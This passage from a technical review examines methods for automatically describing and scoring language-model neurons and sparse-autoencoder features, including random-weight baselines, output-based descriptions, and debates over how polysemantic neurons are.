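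Part of the trouble is vague wording. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", which makes it unclear what they cover. Descriptions also commonly give a general concept followed by a specific one, such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It isn't clear whether this predicts that the neuron will activate on a question mark, and the description's precision depends on the answer. The researchers removed ambiguous sentences from their tests, so their error rates don't include the mistakes an ordinary reader would make because of this vagueness.

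The audit covers one explainer and one old subject model. A better explainer might well write more accurate descriptions, but the score would still rarely penalise broad ones. Choosing the highest-scoring of many descriptions could even favour broad ones.

### Testing whether the model uses the concept

A neuron can respond to a concept without contributing to what the model does with it. Huang and colleagues therefore added a causal test, in which they swapped activations between two inputs. To test a neuron described as responding to years, the procedure is:

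1. Run the model on "The year after 2023 is", which it should continue with 2024.
2. Run it on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
3. Run the 2023 sentence again, but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
4. Check whether the model now continues with 2001.

If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change. The score is the share of input pairs for which the answer changes as predicted.

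The main experiment used groups of neurons, because the researchers expected concepts to be spread over many of them. They chose a few common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which covered about 80,000 of GPT-4's descriptions. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming the capital of a country. For each task, they ranked neurons by how confidently GPT-4's method linked them to the concept and swapped between 1% and 100% of them. They compared this ranking with choosing neurons at random and with choosing those most active on the relevant words and least active on others.

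On most tasks, the neurons chosen through GPT-4's descriptions had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons described as responding to numbers had more effect than random neurons, but far less than those chosen by their activations. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen by activation accounted for 80% of the effect. Some neurons in these layers clearly matter for the tasks, but GPT-4's descriptions were a poor way to find them.

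Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer, but this is weak evidence against descriptions of individual neurons. A layer's output is a sum over many neurons, so replacing one may change the probabilities slightly without changing the most likely word. Measuring the change in probability would be a fairer test.

Paulo and colleagues later devised an intervention score that measures something more gradual. The subject model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once while the researchers alter one feature. A judge then reads each continuation, and the program measures how probable the judge finds the description after reading it. If z is the description, g the normal continuation and i the altered one, the score is

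S = average of [log p(z | i) − log p(z | g)]

taken over many prompts. With invented numbers, if the log probability of "words about reputation" is −30 after the normal text and −22 after the altered text, that prompt contributes 8. A score near zero means that altering the feature doesn't make the output fit the description any better.

A strong enough alteration can make any feature look easy to describe, for example by forcing the model to repeat one word. The researchers therefore compare features only under alterations of equal strength, measured by how far they shift the model's next-token probabilities (the average KL divergence). In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features of a trained autoencoder scored higher than those of a randomly initialised one, and descriptions written for a feature scored higher than those assigned at random.

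Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. The two scores used different descriptions, one written from the texts that activate a feature and the other from the effects of altering it. One feature had a detection score of only 0.6 because the texts that activate it have no simple property in common, but activating it makes the model produce words about reputation. A low score on input texts may mean that a feature is easier to describe by its effects. Input scores remain more common, and Feldhus and Kopf found in their 2025 survey that most automated scores measure only correlation.

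### Scores from models with random weights

If a score measures how well a description captures what a model has learned, it should be low for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which they revised in January 2026, tested this on Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three versions that had random weights in all or most of their layers:

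- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but keeping the learned vectors that represent the tokens

As a control, they also ran the trained model on noise. They gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so the model couldn't recognise repeated tokens.

They then trained sparse autoencoders on each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and judged them by fuzzing and detection, following Paulo and colleagues' method. In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control's were close to chance. The gap was wider in the smallest models, so the paper's title somewhat overstates its results.

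A model with random weights still treats a token consistently. The word "small" enters as the same vector each time, and each layer transforms it with the same weights. An autoencoder can therefore learn a feature that activates whenever "small" occurs, and the judge can easily recognise that feature from an accurate description. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers preserve the sparse structure of the input, or perhaps even strengthen it, but they don't settle which explains the results.

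To measure the difference that the scores missed, they calculated how evenly each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Features from the randomised models mostly responded to one token or a few. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised versions of the largest model, features that responded to more tokens tended to have lower fuzzing scores. The trained version also had features that responded to many tokens and still scored well. A high score for such a feature is better evidence that the model learned something than the same score for a feature that responds to one word.

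The published examples also show that descriptions of single-word features can be poor. One feature from a fully randomised model activates on "Christian" in all three of its top texts, two of which mention Hans Christian Andersen. Its description refers to proper nouns, objects, places and nouns "often related to religion or technology". Another feature, from a model before training, activates on "trainers" in texts about tennis coaching, medical simulators and sports shoes, but its description begins with people who train others. "The word 'Christian'" and "the word 'trainers'" would have been shorter and more accurate descriptions. The standard instruction for writing descriptions, which says not to focus on listing important tokens, may have contributed.

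A high score still shows that a description helps predict when a unit activates on the kind of text in the test. In the experiments of Paulo and colleagues, descriptions assigned at random had a median score of 0.51 on both fuzzing and detection, and features of an autoencoder with random weights scored 0.55 and 0.54. Descriptions of features from trained autoencoders scored about 0.75. However, a high score doesn't show that the subject model learned the pattern in training or uses it.

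Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing scores with those from a randomised model. They tested only autoencoder features, so the result may not hold for neurons. The same check would take less compute for neurons because it needs no autoencoder. A program could randomise the subject model's weights, describe and score its neurons in the usual way, and measure how much of the original score remains without training.

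## Reading a neuron from its weights and its output

Even a description that predicted every activation of a neuron would leave out what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Two neurons that activate on the same text can therefore get the same description even if they push the model towards different words. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced which neurons contribute to particular answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and often found neurons that responded to similar parts of the input but pushed the answer in opposite directions.

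### From a value vector to a ranking of words

Every language model has a table, the output matrix E, that converts vectors into words. It holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. After the last layer, the model multiplies its final vector with each of these, which gives every token a score called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Geva and colleagues applied the same operation to the value v of a single neuron:

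p = softmax(v · E)

An invented example has three words and vectors of two numbers. The output vectors are (1, 0.5) for "conference", (0.5, 1) for "release" and (−1, 0) for "the". Neuron A has the value (2, 1) and neuron B has the value (0, 2).

| Word | Neuron A, activation 1 | Neuron A, activation −1 | Neuron B, activation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| conference | 2.5 | −2.5 | 1 |
| release | 2 | −2 | 2 |
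| the | −2 | 2 | 0 |

If both neurons activate on "press", A mainly promotes "conference" and B mainly promotes "release". The softmax gives A's three words probabilities of 0.62, 0.37 and 0.01. Tripling the activation keeps their order but changes these values to 0.82, 0.18 and almost zero, so the probabilities mean little on their own. A negative activation reverses the order, so a gated neuron's negative pole promotes the words at the bottom of its ranking.

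To test whether neurons' keys and values agree, Geva and colleagues compared the top word of each neuron's value with the word that came next in the text that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the match rate rose quickly, up to 3.5%. A word picked at random from the vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens would match 0.0004% of the time.

That baseline is too easy to beat, because some words are far more common than others. If "the" makes up one token in twenty, a value that always ranked "the" first would match about 5% of the time. Pairing each value with the top example of another neuron would have been a better comparison. The individual cases are more convincing. One neuron in layer 15 has "part" as its top word, and "part" was the next word in 92% of the 50 texts that activated it most, including one that ends in "owing in large".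 The share was 84% for a neuron in layer 16 whose top word is "line", and one of its texts ends in "one ship of the".

Geva and colleagues picked out the 100 values that gave their top word the highest probability, which are among the clearest cases. Of these, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the top word came next in at least one of the neuron's 50 top texts. One match in 50 is a lenient requirement, yet more than half of the values failed it. Requiring exactly the same word is strict, though, because a value might promote a family of related words. Either way, a program can't reliably work out what a neuron promotes from the word that follows its activating text.

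The method could help with the "press" neuron. One of its top prefixes ends just where "press" would be a natural next word. If "press" were high in the value's ranking, the neuron would probably help predict the word as well as respond to it. But the neuron is in layer 5, where the rankings rarely match the text.

### Why the ranking fails in lower layers

Multiplying a value vector by the output matrix assumes that the vector means the same thing in the neuron's layer as it does after the last layer. Geva and colleagues call this assumption naive and suggest that lower layers may represent words differently. If so, we can't tell from the near-zero agreement in those layers whether their values are meaningful.

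More recent evidence suggests a different reason. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested the assumption by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and concluded that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They studied newer models than the one from 2021, so both findings could be right.

A neuron in a lower layer can also affect much later words, because self-attention carries its output to later positions. Arora and colleagues measured this on 100 web documents, each cut to 128 tokens. For every next word, they found the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the word's logit. In the first layer, more than half of these neurons had activated at a token before the one where the model made the prediction. A ranking of likely next words can't fully describe a neuron whose main effect comes several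 words later and passes through other layers.

### Descriptions written from the output

An explainer can turn a list of promoted words into a description, just as it can with activating text. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways of producing the list:

- VocabProj multiplies the value by the output matrix, after the normalisation that the model applies to its final vector. GPT-4o mini receives the 50 highest and 50 lowest words. This takes one matrix multiplication and no text at all.
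- TokenChange runs the model on 32 random excerpts of 32 tokens, first normally and then with the neuron's activation fixed at a high value. GPT-4o mini receives the words whose logits changed most on average.

The second method also captures effects that pass through later layers. Both methods take far less compute than searching a corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them with descriptions written from activating text, using 80 neurons from each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and several sets of sparse autoencoder features.

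They scored each description twice. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron according to the description and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the neuron's peak activation in each sentence was higher, on average, for the first five. For the output test, the subject model continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the neuron's activation fixed at four strengths. A judge had to pick out these texts from two other sets, which the researchers had produced by amplifying random units instead, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

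On the input test, descriptions of Llama's neurons written from activating text passed in 85.6% of cases, and Choi and colleagues' best-of-many descriptions passed in 89.8%. VocabProj reached 71.2% and TokenChange 74%. A description unrelated to the neuron should pass about half the time, since either of the two averages is equally likely to be higher. Compared with that baseline, VocabProj and TokenChange, which use only output words, gained about 60% and 67% as much as descriptions written from activating text. That is a lot for methods that use no activating text, although even a description that is much too broad can easily pass this test.

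The order reversed on the output test. For features in the residual stream of Google's Gemma-2 2B, the judge picked the right texts 49.2% of the time with descriptions written from activating text, 56.5% with VocabProj and 54.9% with TokenChange. Across all the models, the gaps between the two approaches reached 15 to 30 percentage points on one test or the other. TokenChange has an unfair advantage because it builds its descriptions from the same kind of intervention that the test uses, but VocabProj did about as well without that advantage. The test may also exaggerate effects that are usually small, because it fixes a unit at a high activation throughout a text, which doesn't happen in normal use.

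Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence worked best overall. For Gemma-2, the combinations scored 6% to 10% higher than the best single method on both tests. But on the input test for Llama's neurons, the descriptions by Choi and colleagues, which had already been selected for predicting activations, scored slightly higher than the combinations.

One of the features activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Either fact alone would describe the feature poorly, but together they suggest that it helps the model produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

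Output words can also help where a corpus search finds nothing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used them to find inputs for Gemma-2 autoencoder features that had seemed dead. The same approach might work for the OPT neurons that never activated on 20 million tokens, since their values can be read even if no text activates them.

Features that promote similar output words can have different effects, however. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread compares three features that might matter when a model answers "What is the color of a sapphire?" All three seem related to blue based only on the words they promote most, but only one affected the answer when the researchers reversed its activation. The texts that activate one of the other two, and the later features it feeds into, aren't specific to blue. The article presents ten groups of features chosen because they look alike in this way, so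 it doesn't show how common such lookalikes are.

### Finding the activating tokens in the weights

The weights can also show what a neuron responds to. Each token enters the model as a fixed vector, so a program can take the dot product of a neuron's key with every token's vector and rank the tokens by the result. In the first layer, this would quickly find a neuron that responds to "press". In later layers, the token's own vector is only part of the residual stream, so the ranking is less informative.

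Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, extend this idea to later layers with a method called WeightLens. They apply it to transcoders, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders. A transcoder learns to imitate a whole feed-forward layer, using a larger set of rarely active features in place of the layer's neurons. The procedure starts at the first layer and works upwards:

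1. Multiply the vector through which a feature reads its input with every token's vector, and keep the tokens with unusually high results. For GPT-2, a result has to lie at least four standard deviations from the average.
2. Multiply the same vector with what each feature in earlier layers writes. If an earlier feature stands out, add the tokens already found for it to the list of candidates. If a feature for "journalist" feeds strongly into the one under study, for example, "journalist" becomes a candidate.
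3. Run the model on each candidate token and keep only those that activate the feature.
4. Merge different forms of the same word, and if desired add the words that the feature promotes most.

The third step matters because some candidates will arise by chance. If the first step's results followed a bell curve, one or two of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would pass the upper threshold this way. Golimblevskaia and colleagues have no similar check for the promoted words in the last step, and they warn that these words may be noisy.

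WeightLens uses neither a corpus nor an explainer, so its results don't depend on the choice of text or on an explainer's mistakes. Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that WeightLens descriptions match or exceed those of existing methods for features that respond to a token regardless of context. WeightLens gives no stable description of a feature that depends on context, such as one that activates on "except" only after "everyone".

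For those features they propose a second method, CircuitLens, which does use text. It samples 100 activating texts from across the range of activations, then calculates how much each earlier token contributed to the activation through each attention head. It gives the explainer only the tokens that activated the feature or contributed strongly, and masks the rest of the text. This addresses a weakness of marking only the activating tokens. If a feature activates on names that have already appeared in the text, the marked names have nothing in common, and the explainer has to detect the repetition itself. With full texts, the researchers often got descriptions as vague as "variety of words on variety of topics".

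Either method would need some changes to work on the neurons of a current model. A gated neuron multiplies two readings, so a token that fits the linear vector well has little effect if the gate stays closed. A program would have to compute both readings for each token and combine them. Neurons are also active far more often than transcoder features, which makes it harder to separate a few strong connections from many weak ones.

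*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) studies ordinary neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Their response to context is hard to read from the weights because an attention head divides its attention among all the tokens in a text, so the influence of one word depends on all the others. For some heads, a program can estimate the total by which the attention scores are divided from one representative text and reuse it for other texts. It can then calculate the effect of each surrounding word separately and add the effects up. One neuron found this way distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The method can find neurons that the representative text doesn't activate, so a single short text can replace a search through a large corpus. It is less clear how far the method extends beyond the first layer, because later neurons also depend on the output of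 earlier ones.

### One description for the input and one for the output

ADAG, the system that Arora and colleagues built, keeps the two sides apart. It starts from a set of related prompts, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", and uses a tracing method from Arora and colleagues' earlier paper on neuron circuits to find the neurons that matter for the answers. It then computes two lists of numbers for each neuron and prompt. The first gives the share of the neuron's activation that comes from each input token. The second gives the neuron's contribution to the logit of each likely answer:

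contribution = activation × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the logit changes as the activation changes. In a made-up example, a neuron with an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.2 for "Austin" contributes 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 to the "Austin" logit. If its gradient for "Houston" is −0.1, it contributes −0.3 to the "Houston" logit.

Arora and colleagues took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found the 20 texts that most strongly activated each pole. They used gradients to calculate how much each token contributed to the activation. The eight tokens before the activating one accounted for most of the activation only in the first three layers. In higher layers, an increasing share came from further back. A list of activating tokens, or a rule based on only the last few words, will therefore miss much of what activates these neurons.

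ADAG then groups neurons with similar inputs and outputs. For each pair of neurons, it measures the similarity of their inputs and of their outputs, sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean of the two. A pair with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.3 scores 0.45. If the output similarity is −0.8, the pair scores zero, however similar the inputs are. With 16 groups, 0.1% of the pairs within a group had completely opposite effects on the answers, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method that joins each neuron's input and output lists into one.

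Finally, one explainer describes each group's inputs and another describes its outputs. ADAG scores both descriptions by simulation, as Bills and colleagues did. The table compares these scores with those of human-written descriptions for the capitals task.

| Group of neurons | Input, human | Input, ADAG | Output, human | Output, ADAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.925 | 0.871 | 0.951 | 0.997 |
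| state | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.810 |
| say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| say a location | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.656 | 0.846 |
| Average of all eight groups | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The "say a location" group is the best argument for having two descriptions. Its input description scores 0.465 and its output description 0.846, so someone with only the input description would think the group was hard to understand. On average, ADAG's input descriptions were as good as the human ones, and its output descriptions were better. However, ADAG generates several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, while the people wrote their descriptions without seeing any scores, which gives ADAG an advantage. The comparison also covers only eight groups of neurons on one narrow task, and groups may be easier to describe than single neurons.

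Measuring effects on the output can also help researchers decide which activations need describing. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This adds to their evidence for concentrating on the strongest activations.

### The "John" neuron

Shone and Dunlap, of the AI company Anthropic, argue that neurons look much simpler when read from their outputs. Their main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which promotes "John" both when a prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when a prompt asks about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who read only its activating texts would find password cracking and the Bible, and might well call the neuron polysemantic. Choi and colleagues published an automated description of the neuron that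 covers when it activates but doesn't mention "John".

This neuron also shows why the sign of the activation matters. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so "John" should be near the bottom when words are ranked by how much the neuron's value promotes them. A program that read only the top of that ranking would miss it.

To see how typical this is, Shone and Dunlap interpreted neurons' output vectors with a tool they call the J-lens. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This figure measures what neurons contribute to the output rather than what they respond to, so it doesn't contradict the studies that found neurons responding to unrelated kinds of text. The "John" neuron, for example, responds to two unrelated subjects but counts as contributing one concept. The figure also depends on what counts as unrelated,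 since it is debatable whether "John" is a single concept when it names both a computer program and an evangelist.

They also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make the model recall a fact incorrectly, and that these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This fits Huang and colleagues' earlier finding that swapping one neuron never changed GPT-2 XL's answer.

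A description that covers both a neuron's inputs and its outputs should be more useful for finding neurons that do a particular job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried this in several open models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using their top activating passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readings of their outputs. The researchers then used the chosen neurons' activations to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

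The comparison with keyword and similarity search is fairer, because those methods don't need labelled examples either. It is also a more practical test than a simulation score, since a neuron with a misleading description would make a poor detector. But the neurons were selected using both input and output evidence, so the result doesn't show how much the outputs added beyond the activating text.

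A neuron's output matters more directly when researchers use neurons to change what a model does. Adding the value vectors of selected neurons steered the models about as well as methods that require training. Comparing a fine-tuned model's neurons with the original model's also helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden.

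## Neurons that respond to more than one pattern

The "John" neuron makes sense once we know its output, but a description that predicts when it activates still has to cover both password cracking and the Gospels. A description broad enough for both, such as "computing and religion", also covers many texts that don't activate the neuron.

In an invented example, a neuron activates on 40 of 1,000 passages, of which 24 are about password cracking and 16 are about the Gospels. No other passages cover either subject. The description "computing and religion" fits 200 of the 1,000 passages.

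| Description | Matching passages | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password cracking | 24 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| The Gospels | 16 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Computing and religion | 200 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Password cracking or the Gospels | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Joining the narrow descriptions with "or" solves the problem here, but longer lists are not always better. A description that listed a neuron's 25 top texts would fit all of them but would not help predict how the neuron responds to new text. A list can also hide a simpler pattern. Mu and Andreas's search gave an image neuron the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", although the neuron detects vertical rails. So when a method returns several descriptions, we need to know whether each one improves predictions on new text and whether they describe different patterns.

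### Splitting a description into conditions

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, divide the work among several agents, most of which are language models with separate instructions:

1. Collect the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, from chat logs and web pages, and mark the activating tokens. GPT-4o writes broad descriptions that keep every plausible clue.
2. GPT-4o splits these descriptions into separate conditions, each a full sentence beginning "This neuron activates when" or "This neuron fires when".
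3. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector. A program groups similar vectors and keeps the sentence closest to the centre of each group.
4. GPT-4o revises each remaining sentence in up to five rounds. In each round it sees the earlier versions with their scores and writes eight new candidates, and the program keeps the best. The score is the usual simulation score, with a specially trained Llama model as the judge.

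Liu and colleagues applied this to four layers in each of three models. In each layer they took the 200 neurons that were active most often. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Subject model | Descriptions per neuron | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

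Revision raised the score in all twelve layers, by about 0.05 to 0.10. In a check on 20 Llama neurons, the gains levelled off after about five rounds. Some of the improvement may come from picking the highest scorer among up to 40 candidates. The paper mentions only one set of held-out texts for scoring, and if those texts were used both to pick the winners and to compute the final scores, the final scores will be slightly too high.

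Both versions in the table use the same number of descriptions, so the gain measures the effect of revising them. It doesn't show that several descriptions predict activations better than one. Liu and colleagues print their results beside single descriptions written by Choi and colleagues' method, but they don't give scores for that comparison.

The numbers of descriptions are also hard to interpret. Neurons that are active unusually often may well have more patterns than most. A bigger problem is that the program groups GPT-4o's sentences rather than the texts, so it can count several patterns when GPT-4o describes one pattern in several incompatible ways, which happens easily. Choi and colleagues' candidate descriptions for the neuron that responds to the letters "ab" included ones about capital letters, stability and official documentation. The program would probably have grouped those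 into three or four patterns.

The printed examples suggest this happened here too. The single description of neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B covers the names of certain American cities, including Corvallis, Rolla, Pullman and Orono, often mentioned near a university. All the cities it lists are university towns. *NeuronScope* replaces this with three descriptions, which are the token "Rolla", towns known for a notable institution, and any populated place in the world. These describe the same pattern at three levels of generality. If the broadest is accurate, the other two are redundant, and if it isn't, it will predict many activations that don't occur. The single description is more useful than any of the three.

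For neuron 8893 in the same layer, GPT-4o's first descriptions covered words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", the start of comments in code, and faulty code. The procedure split them into 16 conditions and ended with six descriptions. Three of the six are about the symbol "#" or the start of a comment, and none mentions calculation. One also refers to unusual placement of double braces, which the researchers had added to mark activating tokens. Revising the descriptions against activations should have removed this mistake, but it didn't. Choi and colleagues' explainer made the same mistake when it described a neuron as responding to "delimited terms".

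The procedure also takes a lot of computation. A Llama neuron with five descriptions can require 200 candidates, compared with the 25 per pole that Choi and colleagues used. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may rule out describing every neuron in a large model.

PRISM (Kopf et al., 2025) groups the activating texts first and then has a language model describe each group, so errors in the descriptions can't create extra groups. But texts about different subjects may activate a neuron for the same reason. The top texts of the "ab" neuron, for example, shared only those letters and would probably end up in separate groups.

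### Describing features instead

Sparse autoencoders avoid the problem by changing what the explainer has to describe. Suppose that texts about password cracking activate neurons 1 and 2 of a layer, and texts about the Gospels activate neurons 1 and 3. The activations of the three neurons are then (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Neuron 1 needs two descriptions. An autoencoder can learn a feature that multiplies the three activations by 1, 1 and −1, adds the products and subtracts 1:

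- password cracking: 1 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 1
- the Gospels: 1 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0

A second feature with the weights 1, −1 and 1 does the opposite. Each feature now needs only one description. If each also writes back the combination it detects, the autoencoder reproduces the original activations exactly.

Real autoencoders are less exact, and their features may not be easier to describe than neurons. Ye and colleagues had found the two about equally hard to interpret by hand, and in October 2025 they also compared them automatically. They ran SAEBench, a set of tests for autoencoders, on five models and treated each neuron as if it were a feature. They used autoencoders that other groups had already trained on the output of feed-forward layers.

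Four of the measures need explaining:

- The description score is the share of correct answers in a yes-or-no test modelled on those of Paulo and colleagues.
- The probing score measures how well a few features can identify a known property of a text, such as its sentiment.
- The splitting score rises when a simple concept, such as "starts with S", is divided among several features, so lower is better.
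- The separation score measures how well removing 20 features breaks a misleading association, such as one between gender and profession, without damaging the rest.

The table gives results for the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, in that order. "Ten strongest" means that Ye and colleagues kept only the ten largest activations in the layer at each token and set the rest to zero.

| Measure | All neurons | Ten strongest | Autoencoder | Neurons with random weights |
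|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.68 / 0.66 |
| Probing | 0.83 / 0.88 | 0.77 / 0.83 | 0.85 / 0.88 | 0.80 / 0.84 |
| Splitting | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.09 / 0.10 | 0.01 / 0.00 |
| Separation | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.00 / 0.05 |
| Variation retained | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.16 / 0.24 | 0.70 / 0.59 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the difference is minimal because most of the gaps are much smaller than the variation between runs and settings. That is a fair reading of the raw scores, but large variation also makes a real difference hard to detect. Comparison with the random model suggests that the gap in description scores matters more than it seems. In Gemma, trained neurons score only 0.03 higher than random ones, whereas the autoencoder's features score 0.10 higher than random ones. In Llama, the margins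 are about 0.10 and 0.16.

Keeping only the ten strongest neurons closes about 85% of that gap in both models, but those neurons account for only 16% of the variation in the layer's output in Gemma and 24% in Llama. The autoencoders account for 70% in Gemma and 59% in Llama.

The neurons' perfect splitting score is little evidence of what they learned in training, because neurons with random weights score almost as well. The autoencoder's lead is widest on separation, the measure closest to the purpose of autoencoders, but Ye and colleagues found that the separation results were highly unstable.

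They also tried to change one fact about an entity, such as a country's capital, without changing others, such as its continent. With both neurons and features, the intended fact changed in no more than 1.2% of cases. The other facts stayed the same at least 94% of the time, but they would also stay the same if the edits did nothing.

The two methods can get similar scores and still find different things. Ye and colleagues compared Gemma's neurons with the features of a transcoder for the same layer by measuring the similarity between the vectors that each one writes. Only 5.7% of the neurons had a near-identical feature, 41% had none that was even roughly similar, and 66% of the features had no similar neuron. The comparison doesn't show whether the transcoder separated mixtures into their parts or introduced concepts that the layer doesn't use.

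Neurons that closely match a transcoder feature are more likely to respond to a pattern that people can understand. In samples read by hand, 27 of 50 such neurons showed no clear pattern, compared with 41 of 50 neurons without a similar feature.

Features were about as easy to recognise by hand as neurons. They should have been much easier if most neurons were mixtures of unrelated concepts and autoencoders separated those concepts well. The autoencoders may separate concepts poorly, fewer neurons may be mixtures than researchers assumed, or the reader's standard may have been too strict to show a difference.

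### "Recursive generalization"

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that few neurons are arbitrary mixtures. He had helped develop the superposition hypothesis and started OpenAI's project to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, so he was disputing his own earlier view. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

His first target is the image neuron that responds to animals' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. According to the Hindustan Times, the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The last two are valuable evidence, because the description "animals' faces and cars" would wrongly predict a response to the dobermann.

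For neurons whose patterns don't all share a single property, he proposes what he calls recursive generalization. His example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy". Later in training, it also detected "diy", which contains "iy", and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Each new pattern is related to the one before it, but the first and last have nothing visible in common, so someone who saw the neuron only after training could easily call it polysemantic.

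If superposition explains such a neuron instead, many other pairings of concepts would have worked equally well, so knowing one of the neuron's patterns would tell us almost nothing about the rest. If Cammarata is right, however, a program that has found "diy" could look for more patterns among the word's synonyms, spellings and usual contexts, and test each by running the model on it.

The essay's most controlled evidence comes from image models. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 network were interpretable. Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% of them are interpretable after changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for cars in general where a larger network has separate neurons for different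 kinds of car. Superposition would lead us to expect more neurons that respond to unrelated mixtures in the smaller networks.

For language models, he estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He says results were similar in models with up to trillions of parameters. In a companion paper, Tigges and colleagues also find that most neurons have one dominant role, though they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

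The estimate counts poles, and each neuron has two, so it doesn't translate directly into a share of neurons. If one pole in ten has no single main pattern, the share of neurons with at least one such pole is between 10% (when these poles always occur in pairs on the same neuron) and 20% (when they never do). The other 80% to 90% of neurons would each have one main pattern at each pole. Many of these would still respond to two different patterns, which might or might not be related.

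### From 1.7% to 90%

In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI counted 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons as interpretable. As thezvi points out, this figure is not comparable with the 90% from three years later, so the difference does not show how much progress was made in that time.

The 2023 figure is based on whether GPT-4's description of a neuron captured more than half of the variance in its activation. The 2026 figure is based on a judgment of whether the texts that activate a pole belong together. A neuron can easily meet the second standard but not the first. For example, it might respond only to the word "press", but with a strength that depends on the rest of the sentence. The texts that activate it would belong together, yet the description "the word 'press'" could still capture less than half of the variance.

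Qwen3-32B is also much larger and newer than GPT-2 XL, and the researchers now have better language models to help them. In 2023, GPT-4 had to write a short description from a handful of texts, whereas an auditor can keep looking for what the texts have in common.

Cammarata has also gone back to GPT-2 XL and, according to the Hindustan Times, now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way. Since the model is the same as in 2023, the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from the tools, the criterion or both. Scoring the new descriptions with the 2023 test would show how much comes from each. If only a few per cent passed, most of the rise would be due to the easier criterion.

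### What counts as one job

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

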